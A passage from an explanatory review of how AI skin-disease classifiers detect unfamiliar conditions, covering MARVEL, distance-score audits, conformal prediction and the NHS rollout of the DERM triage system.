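For the same 1,000 patients and invented error rate, naming a condition for everyone gives 400 penalty points, 200 for the unlisted conditions and 200 for errors on the listed ones. Referring everyone also gives 400. Using the detector at the setting in either column of the earlier table gives about 342, and using the cut-off in the middle gives about 312. At its best, the detector reduces the penalty by a little over a fifth.

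Roy and colleagues found the lowest cost on their test set when the detector caught 92% of outliers. The unrealistic mix of cases probably explains this high figure. If 44% of cases are outliers, the bell-curve calculation gives the lowest cost when the detector catches about 94% of them, close to the published result. If 20% are outliers, the figure falls to about 72%. A clinic that copied the published cut-off could therefore refer far more patients than the cost matrix justifies.

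The new loss had a lower penalty than the reject class at every cut-off the team compared. This is good evidence that it is the better detector, but the penalties are too crude to measure harm to patients, and Guha Roy and Ren describe them as simplifications. Mistaking a rare cancer for a harmless cyst carries a penalty of 1 point, the same as mistaking eczema for psoriasis. If the penalty for misnaming an unlisted condition were 10 points, the system in the example should abstain whenever q is above about 2.4%. With a detector this weak, it would then refer nearly everyone.

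### MARVEL and the problem of rare but trained diseases

Google's design does not try to name scarce conditions. A patient with rosacea, which had fewer than 100 cases in the dataset, should get a referral even though any dermatologist could name the disease. In *MARVEL*, Anudeep and Sundaresan (2026) try to keep scarce conditions among the possible diagnoses and still detect conditions absent from the training data. This is difficult because a network trained on few images of a disease tends to respond to it much as it would to one it was not trained on.

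For skin, they used the ISIC 2019 images and thinned them until the most common disease had 50 times as many training images as the least common, which had 72. Their system, MARVEL, has one shared network and three classifiers on top of it, which differ in how strongly they favour scarce diseases. During training, each classifier adds a margin to the raw score of every rival c of the correct disease y:

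margin = τ · log(n_c / n_y)

Here n is the number of training images of a disease, and τ is 0, 1 or 2 depending on the classifier. If the correct disease has 72 images and the rival has 3,600, the margin with τ = 1 is log 50, or 3.9. In the softmax formula, this margin multiplies the rival's exponential by 50, so the network has to score the disease with fewer images much higher to reach the same loss. With τ = 2 the factor is 2,500.

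The three classifiers, unlike a standard one, also scale each image's features to length one, which places every image on a sphere. They describe each disease by a direction and by how tightly its images cluster around that direction. Earlier classifiers of this type compared only directions and drew straight boundaries between diseases, but MARVEL's scoring formula allows curved boundaries.

Each of the three classifiers has an extra answer for unfamiliar images, and a fourth classifier only distinguishes familiar images from unfamiliar ones. The detection score averages the fourth classifier's output with the average probability that the other three assign to the extra answer. Anudeep and Sundaresan trained these outputs using 100 categories of everyday photographs as the unfamiliar images.

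They then tested the detector on five kinds of unfamiliar input. The last column gives the share of unfamiliar images that the detector accepts as familiar when it accepts 95% of familiar ones, with known conditions as the positive class.

| Unfamiliar images | AUROC | Pass as familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | 1.000 | 0% |
| Smartphone pictures of skin lesions | 0.988 | 3.5% |
| Artificially damaged images | 0.964 | 16.3% |
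| Diabetic foot ulcers | 0.870 | 49.8% |
| Skin diseases withheld from training | 0.540 | 94.7% |
| Average | 0.872 | 32.9% |

The detector did barely better than guessing on withheld diseases. This result matters most for conditions missing from the training data, but the average obscures it. Among the 1,000 patients, the detector would catch 11 of the 200 with an unlisted condition and refer 40 of the other 800. Referring 5% of patients at random would catch 10 of the 200.

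The everyday photographs used in training probably contributed, because they teach the network to tell skin pictures from other pictures, and a picture of a skin disease absent from training is still a skin picture. Pacheco and colleagues' filter in the ISIC contest, which separated plain skin from lesions, failed in a similar way. The near-perfect score on smartphone pictures has limited value for the same reason. Those pictures show skin cancers and other lesions like the ones in training, so the detector is responding to the camera. A patient with a melanoma that the classifier could have identified gets a referral because the picture was taken with a phone.

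Even so, 0.540 was the best result of the six methods compared, and the others scored between 0.447 and 0.534. Anudeep and Sundaresan left Google's loss out of the comparison because, they say, newer methods handle scarce classes better. They also criticise Google's work for testing only new diseases and not other kinds of unfamiliar image. That criticism is reasonable, but their own method is weakest on new diseases, so a direct comparison would have been useful.

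### Results on withheld diseases by 2026

Two other recent studies used a larger test, training models on 40 of the conditions in SD-198 and treating the other 158 as unfamiliar.

*Hierarchical Vision-Language Learning for Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lai, Lu and colleagues, 2025) started from CLIP and used no real outlier diseases in training. The method cuts each image into patches at two finer scales and looks for those at the edge of a lesion, where the skin resembles the disease without showing it clearly. The network then learns to assign equal probability to every known disease on these patches, as in outlier exposure. Its AUROC was 0.733, compared with 0.63 to 0.72 for eight other methods.

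Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CHILD*, added a doctor. Patients arrive one at a time, and the system may ask a physician about at most 5% of them. It asks about cases that score just on the familiar side of the boundary, where a missed disease is most likely. It stores the features of each reviewed case and adjusts the score of later patients according to their similarity to the stored ones:

new score = old score + 0.08 × (similarity to the nearest familiar case − similarity to the nearest unfamiliar case + H)

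Here, a low score means that a case is unfamiliar. H is zero unless the image's similarity to a confirmed unfamiliar case or to a familiar one reaches 0.8. It is then +1 or −1, depending on which similarity is higher. If a patient's image has a similarity of 0.9 to the unfamiliar case and 0.6 to the familiar one, the score falls by 0.08 × 1.3, or about 0.10.

The table compares these results with the earlier ones. The last column treats known conditions as positive, which is probably how Google calculated its figure.

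| Detector | Images | Known conditions | Withheld conditions | AUROC | Pass as familiar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, hierarchical loss | Teledermatology | 26 | 65 | 0.794 | 65.9% |
| Lai and colleagues | SD-198 | 40 | 158 | 0.733 | 74.5% |
| Ye and colleagues, with doctors | SD-198 | 40 | 158 | 0.762 | 73.7% |
| Lai and colleagues | ISIC 2019 | 4 | 4 | 0.858 | 56.1% |
| Ye and colleagues, with doctors | ISIC 2019 | 4 | 4 | 0.821 | 67.7% |
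| MARVEL | ISIC 2019 | 6 | 2 | 0.540 | 94.7% |

The table can't rank the methods, because their networks and amounts of training data differ, but it does show how much the results depend on which diseases were withheld. The last three rows use the ISIC 2019 images. Lai et al. and Ye et al. trained on moles, melanomas, dermatofibromas and vascular lesions and withheld two carcinomas and two kinds of keratosis. Anudeep and Sundaresan withheld moles but trained on melanoma, the disease that most resembles them. Their list of withheld diseases also includes melanoma, presumably a mistake for squamous cell carcinoma, the only one of the eight ISIC diseases missing from both their training and withheld lists.

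Doctors' feedback also helped more when fewer diseases were withheld. With four withheld diseases, it raised the underlying detector's AUROC from 0.714 to 0.821. With 158, the AUROC rose only from 0.749 to 0.762. When a doctor confirms one case of a withheld disease, the system gets better at recognising the next case. With only four such diseases, the next case comes soon, but most of the 158 would appear too rarely for that. The larger gain is therefore partly the effect that Lee and Kang measured, in which a detector learns to recognise particular unfamiliar conditions rather than unfamiliar conditions in general. This is still useful in a clinic, since a disease that a doctor has identified once should be easier to catch the next time.

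Ye and colleagues used the datasets' own labels in place of physicians' reviews, so every simulated review was correct. A real physician would sometimes mistake a rare disease for a familiar one, and the system would store that case as evidence that later cases of the disease are familiar too.

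## Audits of detection methods in 2026: what the warning scores miss

Google trained its detector on more than a thousand real cases of unfamiliar disease. Most developers have no such cases, so they use scores that need only familiar images. Many of these scores measure how far a new image lies from the familiar ones. Two audits in 2026 tested such scores on skin images. One found that they often miss ink marks a person would notice at once, and the other found that they can miss information the network's features still contain.

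### Why an unfamiliar disease sits close to a familiar one

A foundation model's features work like map coordinates, as in SkinMap, so a disease that looks like eczema lands among the eczema cases.

Suppose the map has only two coordinates, and the warning score is the squared distance from the eczema average. Eczema patients are scattered around (0, 0) with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. Early cases of mycosis fungoides, a skin lymphoma that can resemble eczema, are scattered in the same way around (1, 0.5), but the system has no label for them. A photograph at the centre of the lymphoma cluster scores 1² + 0.5² = 1.25, which is lower than the eczema patients' average score of 2. A cut-off of 6 accepts 95% of eczema patients and flags only about 16% of lymphoma patients. A photograph of a chair at (30, 40) would score 2,500, far above the cut-off.

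More features help only if one of them separates the new disease from the familiar one, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) describes two ways this can fail. The network may never have learned the distinguishing feature, because it didn't help classify the diseases in the training data. The two diseases then overlap, and no score based on the network's features can separate them. Alternatively, the network may have learned the feature, but a distance score has no information about which features matter for a disease absent from the training data.

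If a third feature, such as the texture of the scale, puts the lymphoma cases three standard deviations from the eczema average, it adds 9 to their squared distance. That is a large increase with only three features, because the average eczema patient scores 3. MONET's list has 1,024 features. If they vary independently, the average eczema patient scores 1,024, with a standard deviation of about 45, so an extra 9 is well within the ordinary variation.

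*Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) measured the problem on DINOv2, the general image model that preceded DINOv3. It applied Mahalanobis distance to the model's unchanged features, with a cut-off that accepted 95% of familiar images. When the familiar images showed colon tissue, the detector accepted 0.35% of images of other subjects but 100% of images of withheld types of colon tissue. In five other collections, ranging from food to satellite pictures, it accepted 63% to 89% of images from the withheld classes. None of the six collections shows skin, but the detector failed most where the images looked most alike, and close-ups of rashes look very alike.

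Distances are also unreliable for rare diseases that are in the training data. Anudeep and Sundaresan point out that a few images give a poor estimate of a disease's average position and spread, and that training pulls those images towards the common diseases.

### Ink marks that detectors overlook

Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, tested detection methods on images containing artefacts, which are objects that don't belong in the picture. They sorted ISIC images by hand and used 25,266 without ink, rulers or colour charts to train networks to tell malignant from benign lesions. They then tested 40 detection methods, in 3,795 settings, on 2,358 images with ink marks and 8,964 with colour charts.

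The title refers to a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between basketball players in white shirts often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit. Most of the detectors similarly did better on colours closer to those of the lesions, which are reddish brown on average in the dataset. They detected red ink better than green, purple or black ink, and red, orange and yellow charts better than green, blue, black and grey ones.

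| What the score uses | Methods | Average fall in AUROC on off-colour artefacts |
|---|---|---|
| The network's internal features | 17 | 7.1 points |
| The network's output or second-to-last layer | 13 | 1.5 points |
| A network trained differently, for example with a reject class | 5 | 6.5 points |
| A separate model | 5 | 6.8 points |

These averages combine ink, where the effect was large, with charts, where it was small. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of about 0.77 on red ink and 0.64 on the other inks, but 0.97 and 0.95 on the two groups of charts. The paper's headline comparison covers only red and black ink, and the AUROC was 31.5% higher for red.

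The output-based scores look more robust partly because their performance had little room to fall. On the lesion-coloured charts, ten of the thirteen had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.66. On off-colour ink, however, twelve of the thirteen did better than Mahalanobis distance, so neither kind of score is safer for every artefact.

There is good evidence that colour causes the difference. When the team digitally recoloured the charts and changed nothing else, most methods still did worse on the off-colour versions. The team also trained networks on chest X-rays, in which the heart appears bright, and added small squares to the test images. Mahalanobis distance detected bright squares better than dark ones. After the team darkened the hearts in the training images, the method detected dark squares better.

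The published scores are probably higher than a clinic would get. For each method, the team reported the setting that worked best on the artefacts, and a clinic could not choose settings that way without examples of what it hoped to detect. One setting for Mahalanobis distance is which layer of the network the features come from, and the advantage for red ink disappeared with one of the layers tested.

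Missed ink marks can lead to wrong diagnoses. The classifier's accuracy fell by about 20 points on images with purple ink and 9 points on images with black ink.

Anthony and colleagues attribute the effect to Mahalanobis distance and similar scores giving less weight to directions in which familiar images already vary a lot. Colour varies widely among skin lesions, and they found that the directions most sensitive to the artefacts' colour tended to be those with the most variation (a rank correlation of 0.47). A large change in colour therefore adds little to the distance.

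Their remedy is to find the five directions that best separate lesion-coloured artefacts from off-colour ones, remove them from the features, and use the remaining features to calculate the distance. They chose the directions using the charts and tested the remedy on ink, so it was not fitted to the test data. It clearly narrowed the gap for several feature-based methods. Randomly varying the colours during training was less reliable, helping some methods and harming others. Strong variation also lowered the classifier's accuracy by 5.5 points.

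The remedy may not work for unfamiliar diseases, which the skin tests did not include. A developer needs examples of the unwanted variation to find the five directions. Colour is also a diagnostic sign in dermatology, so removing it could discard the only feature that separates a new disease from an old one. But if the developer keeps colour, the score would discount a disease that differs from familiar ones mainly in colour as much as it discounts black ink.

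The audit's main finding also doesn't mean that look-alike diseases are easy to detect, because an unfamiliar disease is the lesion itself, not an extra object beside it like a red ink mark.

### Information that distance scores do not use

Tran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Accessible*, examined networks trained to hide where an image came from. This method, domain-adversarial training, pairs the disease classifier with a second branch that tries to identify the source, and adjusts the features until that branch fails. Developers use it to make a classifier work equally well on images from different clinics.

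Tran compared 13 trained networks at three strengths of a penalty that pushes information about the lesion and information about its surroundings into separate features. Each network described a lesion with only 16 features. The familiar images were dermoscopic and came from ISIC, and the unfamiliar ones came from PAD-UFES-20, the Brazilian smartphone set. Tran names the 2018 ISIC data, but the eight classes and 5,067 test images fit the 2019 set better, since 5,067 is a fifth of its 25,331 images.

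The penalty changed the shape of the feature map enormously. One measure is the condition number, the variance in the map's most stretched direction divided by the variance in its least stretched. It rose from about 76 without the penalty to 560 and then to 5,330. The detectors' performance hardly moved:

| Method | Penalty 0 | Penalty 1 | Penalty 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
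| Distance to the tenth-nearest training image | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Energy, a score from the classifier's raw outputs | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Probe trained to tell the two sources apart (logistic regression) | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Probe trained to tell the two sources apart (random forest) | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

The figures are AUROCs, so 0.40 is worse than guessing. The smartphone pictures were closer to the averages of the ISIC diseases than ISIC's own test images were, with a median squared distance of 8.6 against 13.5 in the networks without the penalty. A cut-off that accepted 95% of ISIC images would have accepted about 98% of the smartphone ones. Tran tried eight scores, and their average AUROCs over the 13 networks ranged from 0.39 to 0.45.

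The probes show that the features still contained information about the source. But each probe learned from labelled examples of both sources, which a detector does not have. A developer about to install a system in a new clinic could collect pictures there and train such a probe, but nobody can do that for a disease that no one has noticed yet.

This test was also unusually hard because, as Tran acknowledges, the adversarial branch had learned to hide the very source being tested, PAD-UFES. The result may therefore not apply to other sources. If the classifier also names the diseases in the smartphone pictures correctly, there is no reason to flag them. But a new clinic usually brings new diseases along with a new camera, and training that hides differences between clinics could also hide some signs of those diseases.

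For comparison, Tran tested one ordinary network without adversarial training. Its distance scores averaged 0.83 and its probes reached 0.98 to 1.00. That network had 2,048 features instead of 16 and a different design, so the comparison doesn't prove that adversarial training caused the failure. But it does show that even a conventional network's features can contain information that distance scores miss.

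### No direct test on the dermatology foundation models

No published study appears to have tested these detectors on PanDerm, MONET, DermLIP or DermFM-Zero using diseases known to be absent from the model's pretraining. Anthony and colleagues excluded foundation models because their pretraining had probably included the public test images or similar artefacts.

The closest evidence is a nearest-neighbour test by Kunwor and colleagues, which did not evaluate any detection method. On SCIN, MONET scored 0.14 (0 is chance), lower than DermLIP and even the general model DINOv3. When diseases cluster this loosely, distance to a cluster is a weak guide to whether a condition was absent from training. The study did not check which SCIN conditions appeared in the models' pretraining data, and it left PanDerm for later work.

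Tests of similar models in other specialties are discouraging. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (Ju, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) examined models that match images to text, as DermFM-Zero does. The detection score was the highest softmax probability among the listed condition names. An eye model that recognised its listed conditions with an AUROC of 0.94 scored only 0.54 at flagging eye diseases missing from the list. A general medical model also scored 0.54, and a tissue model scored 0.56.

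Adding descriptions of the disease, the body part and the type of image to the prompts raised these figures to between 0.63 and 0.71. Also fine-tuning on 50 images per listed condition raised them to between 0.70 and 0.78. Ju and colleagues withheld the diseases from the list of names but not from pretraining, so a disease missing from both could be even harder to detect. They name ISIC 2019 among their datasets, but their benchmark table covers only eye, tissue and chest images.

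A method from pathology would be fairly easy to try on skin. Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images*, describe each known disease by combining two sets of features, one from its name and synonyms and one from a single example slide:

w = normalise(½ · image features + ½ · text features)

One detection method scores a new slide by its highest similarity to a set of descriptions that combine image and text features. A low score means the slide is unfamiliar. On more than 14,700 slides, including rare diseases, the method outperformed 40 others. DermLIP, MONET and DermFM-Zero also produce both image and text features, so a similar test for them would need only one photograph of each listed condition.

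Finding diseases absent from the models' training data would be harder. DermLIP is the best candidate for this because researchers can search the captions of its public training set, Derm1M.

### Conformal prediction: a set of diagnoses with a guaranteed hit rate

Conformal prediction replaces the single diagnosis with a set of likely ones, which includes the right diagnosis for a share of patients that the developer chooses, such as 90%. It works with any trained classifier, but it does not flag unfamiliar images.

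The developer first collects a calibration set, labelled cases that the model did not train on. For each case, the developer calculates a misfit score, for example one minus the share that the model gave to the correct diagnosis. With n cases and an allowed miss rate of α, the cut-off is the score at this position, counting from the smallest and rounding up:

position = (n + 1) × (1 − α)

With 19 calibration cases and α = 0.1, the cut-off is the 18th smallest score, because 20 × 0.9 = 18. If that score is 0.90, each new patient's set contains every disease with a misfit of 0.90 or less, which means a share of at least 10%.

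If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 19, the misfit score of that patient's true disease is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has an 18/20, or 90%, chance of falling in the lowest 18. This guarantee holds even for a poor classifier, though its sets will be larger.

The 90% is an average over both the calibration sets a developer might have drawn and the diseases patients have. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that an unlucky calibration set can give poor coverage. With only 19 calibration cases, about one developer in twelve would get a cut-off whose true hit rate is below 80%. If one patient in ten has a rare disease, a method can also reach 90% overall by including the right answer for 95% of patients with common diseases but only 45% of those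 with rare ones. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that the overall rate held on HAM10000's test images, which show only the seven conditions on the classifier's list.

Li and Yu (2026), in *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, check such promises for each disease separately. Their method adds a penalty for harmful actions, such as sending a patient with melanoma to routine follow-up, and then tests on separate data whether the error rate stays within a limit. With a limit of 5%, it certified the claim for the ISIC 2019 images as a whole but not for squamous cell carcinoma, which is rare in that dataset. Rare diseases are hard to certify because, even with no errors, a developer needs 59 cases to show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 5%. The method can't give a result for a disease that is missing from the list, because there are no cases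 to test.

### Why the guarantee lapses for an unlisted disease

*Full Conformal Adaptation of Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses the standard definition of a prediction set as a subset of a fixed list of labels. A disease outside the list therefore cannot be in the set, whatever the cut-off.

In the earlier hypothetical example, a doctor types three names into DermFM-Zero. With the same cut-off, the set includes every name with a share of at least 10%.

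| Candidate name | Psoriasis photograph | Lymphoma photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Psoriasis | 67% | 27% |
| Eczema | 24% | 72% |
| Ringworm | 9% | 1% |
| Prediction set | Psoriasis, eczema | Psoriasis, eczema |

The patient with psoriasis and the patient with lymphoma get the same set of possible diagnoses, which includes psoriasis but cannot include lymphoma. The counting argument fails because lymphoma has no misfit score to rank and the calibration patients all had one of the three listed diseases.

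The size of the set gives no warning either. *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model* (2025), which applies the method to skin lesions, treats a longer set as a sign that an image is difficult for the model, but here both sets contain two diagnoses. If the model had given eczema a share of 95%, the lymphoma patient's set would have contained only eczema, which a doctor could easily read as near certainty.

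The share of a clinic's patients whose list of possible diagnoses includes the right one falls in proportion to the share with diseases outside the model's label set. In Google's teledermatology data, conditions outside the main 26 made up about 20% of cases. A method calibrated on the 26 to include the right diagnosis 90% of the time would do so for 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of all patients. Listing all 26 conditions for every patient would raise this only to 80%.

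*Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) restores the guarantee by adding a "joker", a symbol that stands for every label missing from the calibration data. A set that contains eczema, psoriasis and the joker counts as correct for the lymphoma patient. The method draws on Good–Turing estimation, which uses the number of labels seen exactly once to estimate how often a new one will appear. If 30 of 1,000 calibration patients had a diagnosis no other patient shared, about 3% of future patients should have a condition absent from the calibration data.

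The joker indicates only that the disease may be an unlisted one, and the restored guarantee is still an average over all patients. A 90% target allows ten misses per hundred patients, so if three of them have an unlisted disease, a method could omit the joker for all three and still meet the target.

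## DERM in the NHS: a system that can discharge patients without a dermatologist

The detectors in the last two sections are research tools. DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy), which is already in clinical use, has simpler safeguards. The London company Skin Analytics makes DERM, which analyses pictures of skin lesions for signs of cancer. *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that DERM is going live in all 18 NHS trusts in South East England from autumn 2026. The three-year rollout will cover another 9 million people, and 25 trusts in England already use the system. If DERM classifies a lesion as benign, the trust can discharge the patient without a dermatologist looking at the pictures.

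The NHS wants this because most urgent referrals turn out not to be cancer. NICE, which advises the NHS on new treatments and technologies, assessed DERM in *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) and reports that UK dermatology services receive 1.2 million referrals a year. About 60% are urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer, and only 6% of those prove to be cancer. NHS England estimates in *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* that DERM could take about 30% of cases off the urgent pathway.

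### From referral to discharge

A patient goes through four steps:

1. A GP looks at the lesion and makes an urgent referral for suspected skin cancer.
2. A healthcare assistant, nurse or medical photographer takes pictures with a smartphone and a clip-on dermoscope. Lesions outside DERM's scope go to a dermatologist.
3. DERM checks that each picture shows skin and is neither too dark nor too blurred, then returns a suspected diagnosis within about 20 seconds.
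4. If the diagnosis is benign, the trust can discharge the patient, with advice to watch the lesion and return if it changes. Otherwise an NHS dermatologist reviews the case remotely and decides what to do next.

The GP and the person who takes the photograph may therefore be the only people who see a discharged patient's lesion. A trust can add a "second read", in which a dermatologist reviews the cases that DERM would discharge. NHS England suggests that new sites consider a second read at first and move to autonomous use once they trust their own procedures. It recommends one for patients with black or brown skin until the three-year evidence period ends.

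### What DERM can and cannot name

Skin Analytics' *Instructions For Use* (2026) lists six kinds of suspicious lesion: melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma, basal cell carcinoma, Bowen's disease (an early form of squamous cell carcinoma), actinic keratosis and atypical mole. The benign diagnoses are ordinary mole, seborrhoeic keratosis, dermatofibroma, solar lentigo (an age spot), vascular lesion and a general "benign" category. The list closely resembles the eight training categories of the 2019 ISIC contest, and there is no category for other diseases.

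DERM can return an error message, but its checks only assess the picture. They would reject a picture that doesn't show skin, but a sharp, well-lit picture of a Merkel cell carcinoma would pass. In 2025, trusts sent 117,824 lesions for assessment. DERM gave no result for 2,140 of them (1.8%), because staff could not take a dermoscopic picture, the pictures failed the checks or the connection failed. Those patients went to a clinician. The other lesions presumably all received a diagnosis from DERM's list.

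DERM has a separate cut-off for each of the main suspicious lesion types. The default settings aim to catch 95% of melanomas and squamous cell carcinomas, and 90% of basal cell carcinomas, actinic keratoses and cases of Bowen's disease. If a lesion passes several cut-offs, DERM returns the most serious diagnosis, even if another is more likely.

This rule gives patients with unlisted cancers some protection. Suppose, using invented figures, that the cut-off for basal cell carcinoma is 10%, and that a Merkel cell carcinoma, often a pink or purplish lump, scores 70% as a harmless vascular lesion and 20% as basal cell carcinoma. A classifier that returns only its highest-scoring diagnosis would label it harmless. DERM would return "probable basal cell carcinoma", and a dermatologist would see the case. But if the Merkel cell carcinoma scored 95% as a vascular lesion and 3% as basal cell carcinoma,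 it would pass no cut-off, and the patient could go home with a benign diagnosis.

Skin Analytics warns that DERM does not screen for lesions outside its list and gives Merkel cell carcinoma as an example. It also excludes some patients and lesions altogether:

- patients under 18
- rashes, eczema, infections and other conditions where cancer is not the concern
- lesions under the nails, in the eyes, on mucosal surfaces such as the inside of the mouth, or on the palms and soles
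- open or ulcerated lesions, and lesions that a doctor has already biopsied
- lesions that do not fit in the picture, or that hair, tattoos or scars obscure

According to NICE, these rules make about a quarter of the lesions on the urgent pathway ineligible for DERM. They exclude lesions on the nails, palms and soles, where the SkinMap audit and the Lyon study suggest that models are weak.

A photographer can apply these rules because anyone can see that a lesion is on the sole of a foot. A similar rule wouldn't work for Merkel cell carcinoma, because the lump has no diagnosis until a doctor suspects one or a pathologist examines it.

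| What arrives | What stops it | Where the patient goes |
|---|---|---|
| A blurred picture, or one that does not show skin | DERM's image checks | New picture, or a clinician |
| A lesion on the sole or under a nail | The person taking the picture | Dermatologist |
| A Merkel cell carcinoma that passes a cut-off | DERM, under the wrong name | Dermatologist |
| A Merkel cell carcinoma that passes no cut-off | A second read, if the trust uses one | Home, unless the second reader objects |

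There is no public evidence that DERM uses a foundation model. Skin Analytics describes an ensemble of "AI-based algorithms" and calls the current model JackStack, but does not disclose how it pretrained the networks. NHS hospitals began using DERM in 2020, before models such as PanDerm existed, though the company has replaced the software several times since. Test results for PanDerm or DermFM-Zero therefore cannot be assumed to apply to DERM. DERM's label set would have the same gap however the networks were pretrained.

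The company is also moving beyond hospitals. In June 2026, Skin Analytics (2026) announced DERM Zero, a version certified for ordinary smartphone photographs. Skin Analytics' *Instructions For Use (For Patients)* (2026) cover people who check their own skin, and warn that DERM may not identify rare skin cancers. These users must apply the exclusions themselves, with no GP or photographer to notice that a lesion looks odd. A reassuring result reads "No further action recommended" and advises seeing a professional if the lesion changes, hurts or bleeds. Ordinary photographs also cause more false alarms. In the company's tests, DERM cleared 51% of benign lesions from ordinary photographs alone, compared with 78% when it also had a dermoscopic image.

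### What a 99.5% rule-out rate means

Stanciuc reports that, in Skin Analytics' own monitoring data, DERM finds about 98% of skin cancers and has a negative predictive value of 99.5%. This means that about five of every 1,000 patients DERM clears do have skin cancer.

The two figures are consistent. The company reports more than 25,000 cancers among more than 250,000 patients, or about 100 in every 1,000. DERM would find 98 of those 100 and miss two. If it cleared 400 of the 1,000 patients, which is the company's highest estimate, the two missed cancers would be 0.5% of the cleared group.

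The company expects early discharge to free about 27,000 appointments a year in the South East. If each appointment corresponds to one discharged patient, about 135 people a year would go home with an undiagnosed skin cancer. Many would presumably have a basal cell carcinoma, which rarely spreads, and dermatologists would have missed some of the cancers too.

DERM's 99.5% rule-out rate would hardly change if it missed every case of a rare cancer. Suppose one in 5,000 referred patients has a Merkel cell carcinoma (an invented rate). Of 10,000 patients, two would have this cancer, and DERM would clear about 4,000. If it caught both Merkel cell carcinomas and missed 18 other cancers, its rule-out rate would be 99.55%. If it missed those two as well, the rate would be 99.50%.

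To show that the error rate for Merkel cell carcinoma alone is below 5%, a developer would need the 59 error-free cases mentioned earlier. At one case in 5,000, that means 295,000 referrals, more than the roughly 250,000 patients DERM has assessed since 2020.

Skin Analytics pools rare skin cancers with melanoma and the two common carcinomas in its published accuracy figures. The current version of DERM caught 98.1% of this pooled group (95% confidence interval 97.5% to 98.5%). The width of that interval suggests the group contained roughly 3,000 cancers. If ten of them were rare types, missing all ten would lower the result by only a third of a percentage point. The company has not published the underlying data, so outsiders cannot calculate a separate figure for rare cancers.

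### Comparisons with dermatologists

The most favourable comparison comes from NHS England's *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection* (2024), a white paper by the consultancy Edge Health. It covers only melanoma. The white paper used data on 33,693 lesions that ten hospital services assessed with DERM between April 2022 and January 2024.

| DERM's result | Melanoma | Not melanoma |
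|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 776 | 5,973 |
| Anything else | 59 | 26,885 |

DERM's rule-out rate for melanoma was 99.8% (26,885 of 26,944). Edge Health pooled published studies and found a rate of 98.9% for dermatologists who saw patients in person.

That lead is weak evidence that DERM is better. Only 2.5% of the lesions were melanomas, so clearing every patient without an examination would have scored 97.5%. The dermatologists' figure comes from two studies, with 1,714 lesions in other groups of patients. Dermatologists scored 98.0% in a wider pool of 19 studies, but melanoma was three times as common there, which lowers the score at the same level of skill.

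The bottom row of the table also includes lesions that DERM flagged as other cancers or as precancerous, which a trust would not discharge. DERM sent 19 of the 59 melanomas in that row for review under another suspicious label and cleared the other 40, which is 4.8% of all the melanomas. Most of the 40 were early: 17 were melanoma in situ, which has not grown below the top layer of skin, and eight were lentigo maligna, a slow-growing form of it. If DERM cleared about 40% of all the lesions, roughly three in every 1,000 cleared lesions were melanomas.

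NICE also reviewed two studies in which dermatologists and DERM assessed the same lesions. In a teledermatology study at one centre, DERM caught 63 of 67 cancers (94.0%) and the dermatologists caught 65 (97.0%). They cleared similar shares of harmless lesions, 73.3% for DERM and 71.9% for the dermatologists.

In the other study, DERM detected 96.0% of cancers, and dermatologists who saw the patients in person detected 93.8%. But DERM cleared only 45.0% of the harmless lesions, compared with 77.4% for the dermatologists. For lesions without a biopsy, a single dermatologist made the reference diagnosis, which NICE regarded as a risk of bias.

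NICE found no evidence that DERM is less sensitive than dermatologists, but neither study tested whether the two are equivalent. The teledermatology study was too small to rule out a sizeable difference or to show anything about a cancer that occurs once in several thousand cases.

### NICE's decision and its conditions

In an August 2024 draft of *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions*, NICE called for more research before the NHS used DERM. After formal requests to reconsider, a review panel concluded that NICE's committee had not followed the institute's own framework for early decisions, and that under this framework NICE would have recommended DERM while the company gathered further evidence. NICE changed its position because of this procedural ruling, not a new trial. The final guidance, from May 2025, allows the NHS to use DERM for three years while the company gathers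 that evidence.

The guidance calls for a healthcare professional to review the results of patients with black or brown skin, and for regular monitoring of accuracy. Where necessary, trusts should add further protocols, such as having a professional review other patients' results. NICE can withdraw the guidance if the company fails to collect the evidence.

NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) lists two essential evidence gaps. One is DERM's effect on workload, waiting times and costs. The other is its accuracy on black or brown skin, since the two studies above included almost no patients with black skin. More recent company data show no missed cancers among patients with the two darkest skin types, but the numbers are small. NICE also classed a comparison with ordinary teledermatology as essential until March 2026, when it moved this to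 supporting evidence.

Neither the essential nor the supporting gaps mention rare cancers or diseases outside DERM's list, so the company could meet all of NICE's requirements without showing how often DERM clears a patient with Merkel cell carcinoma.

### What clinicians object to and how the company answers

The clinical experts who advised NICE were worried about patients with conditions that DERM does not recognise, mainly harmless ones. DERM recognises only a few kinds of non-cancerous lesion, whereas a dermatologist would usually identify the others. A patient with an inflammatory disease might leave the urgent pathway with no diagnosis and join the queue for a routine appointment. If many patients did so, dermatologists would see the same people later and save little time. The experts also noted that a dermatologist seeing a patient in person can check the rest of the skin for other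 lesions, although they accepted that services are too busy to do this routinely.

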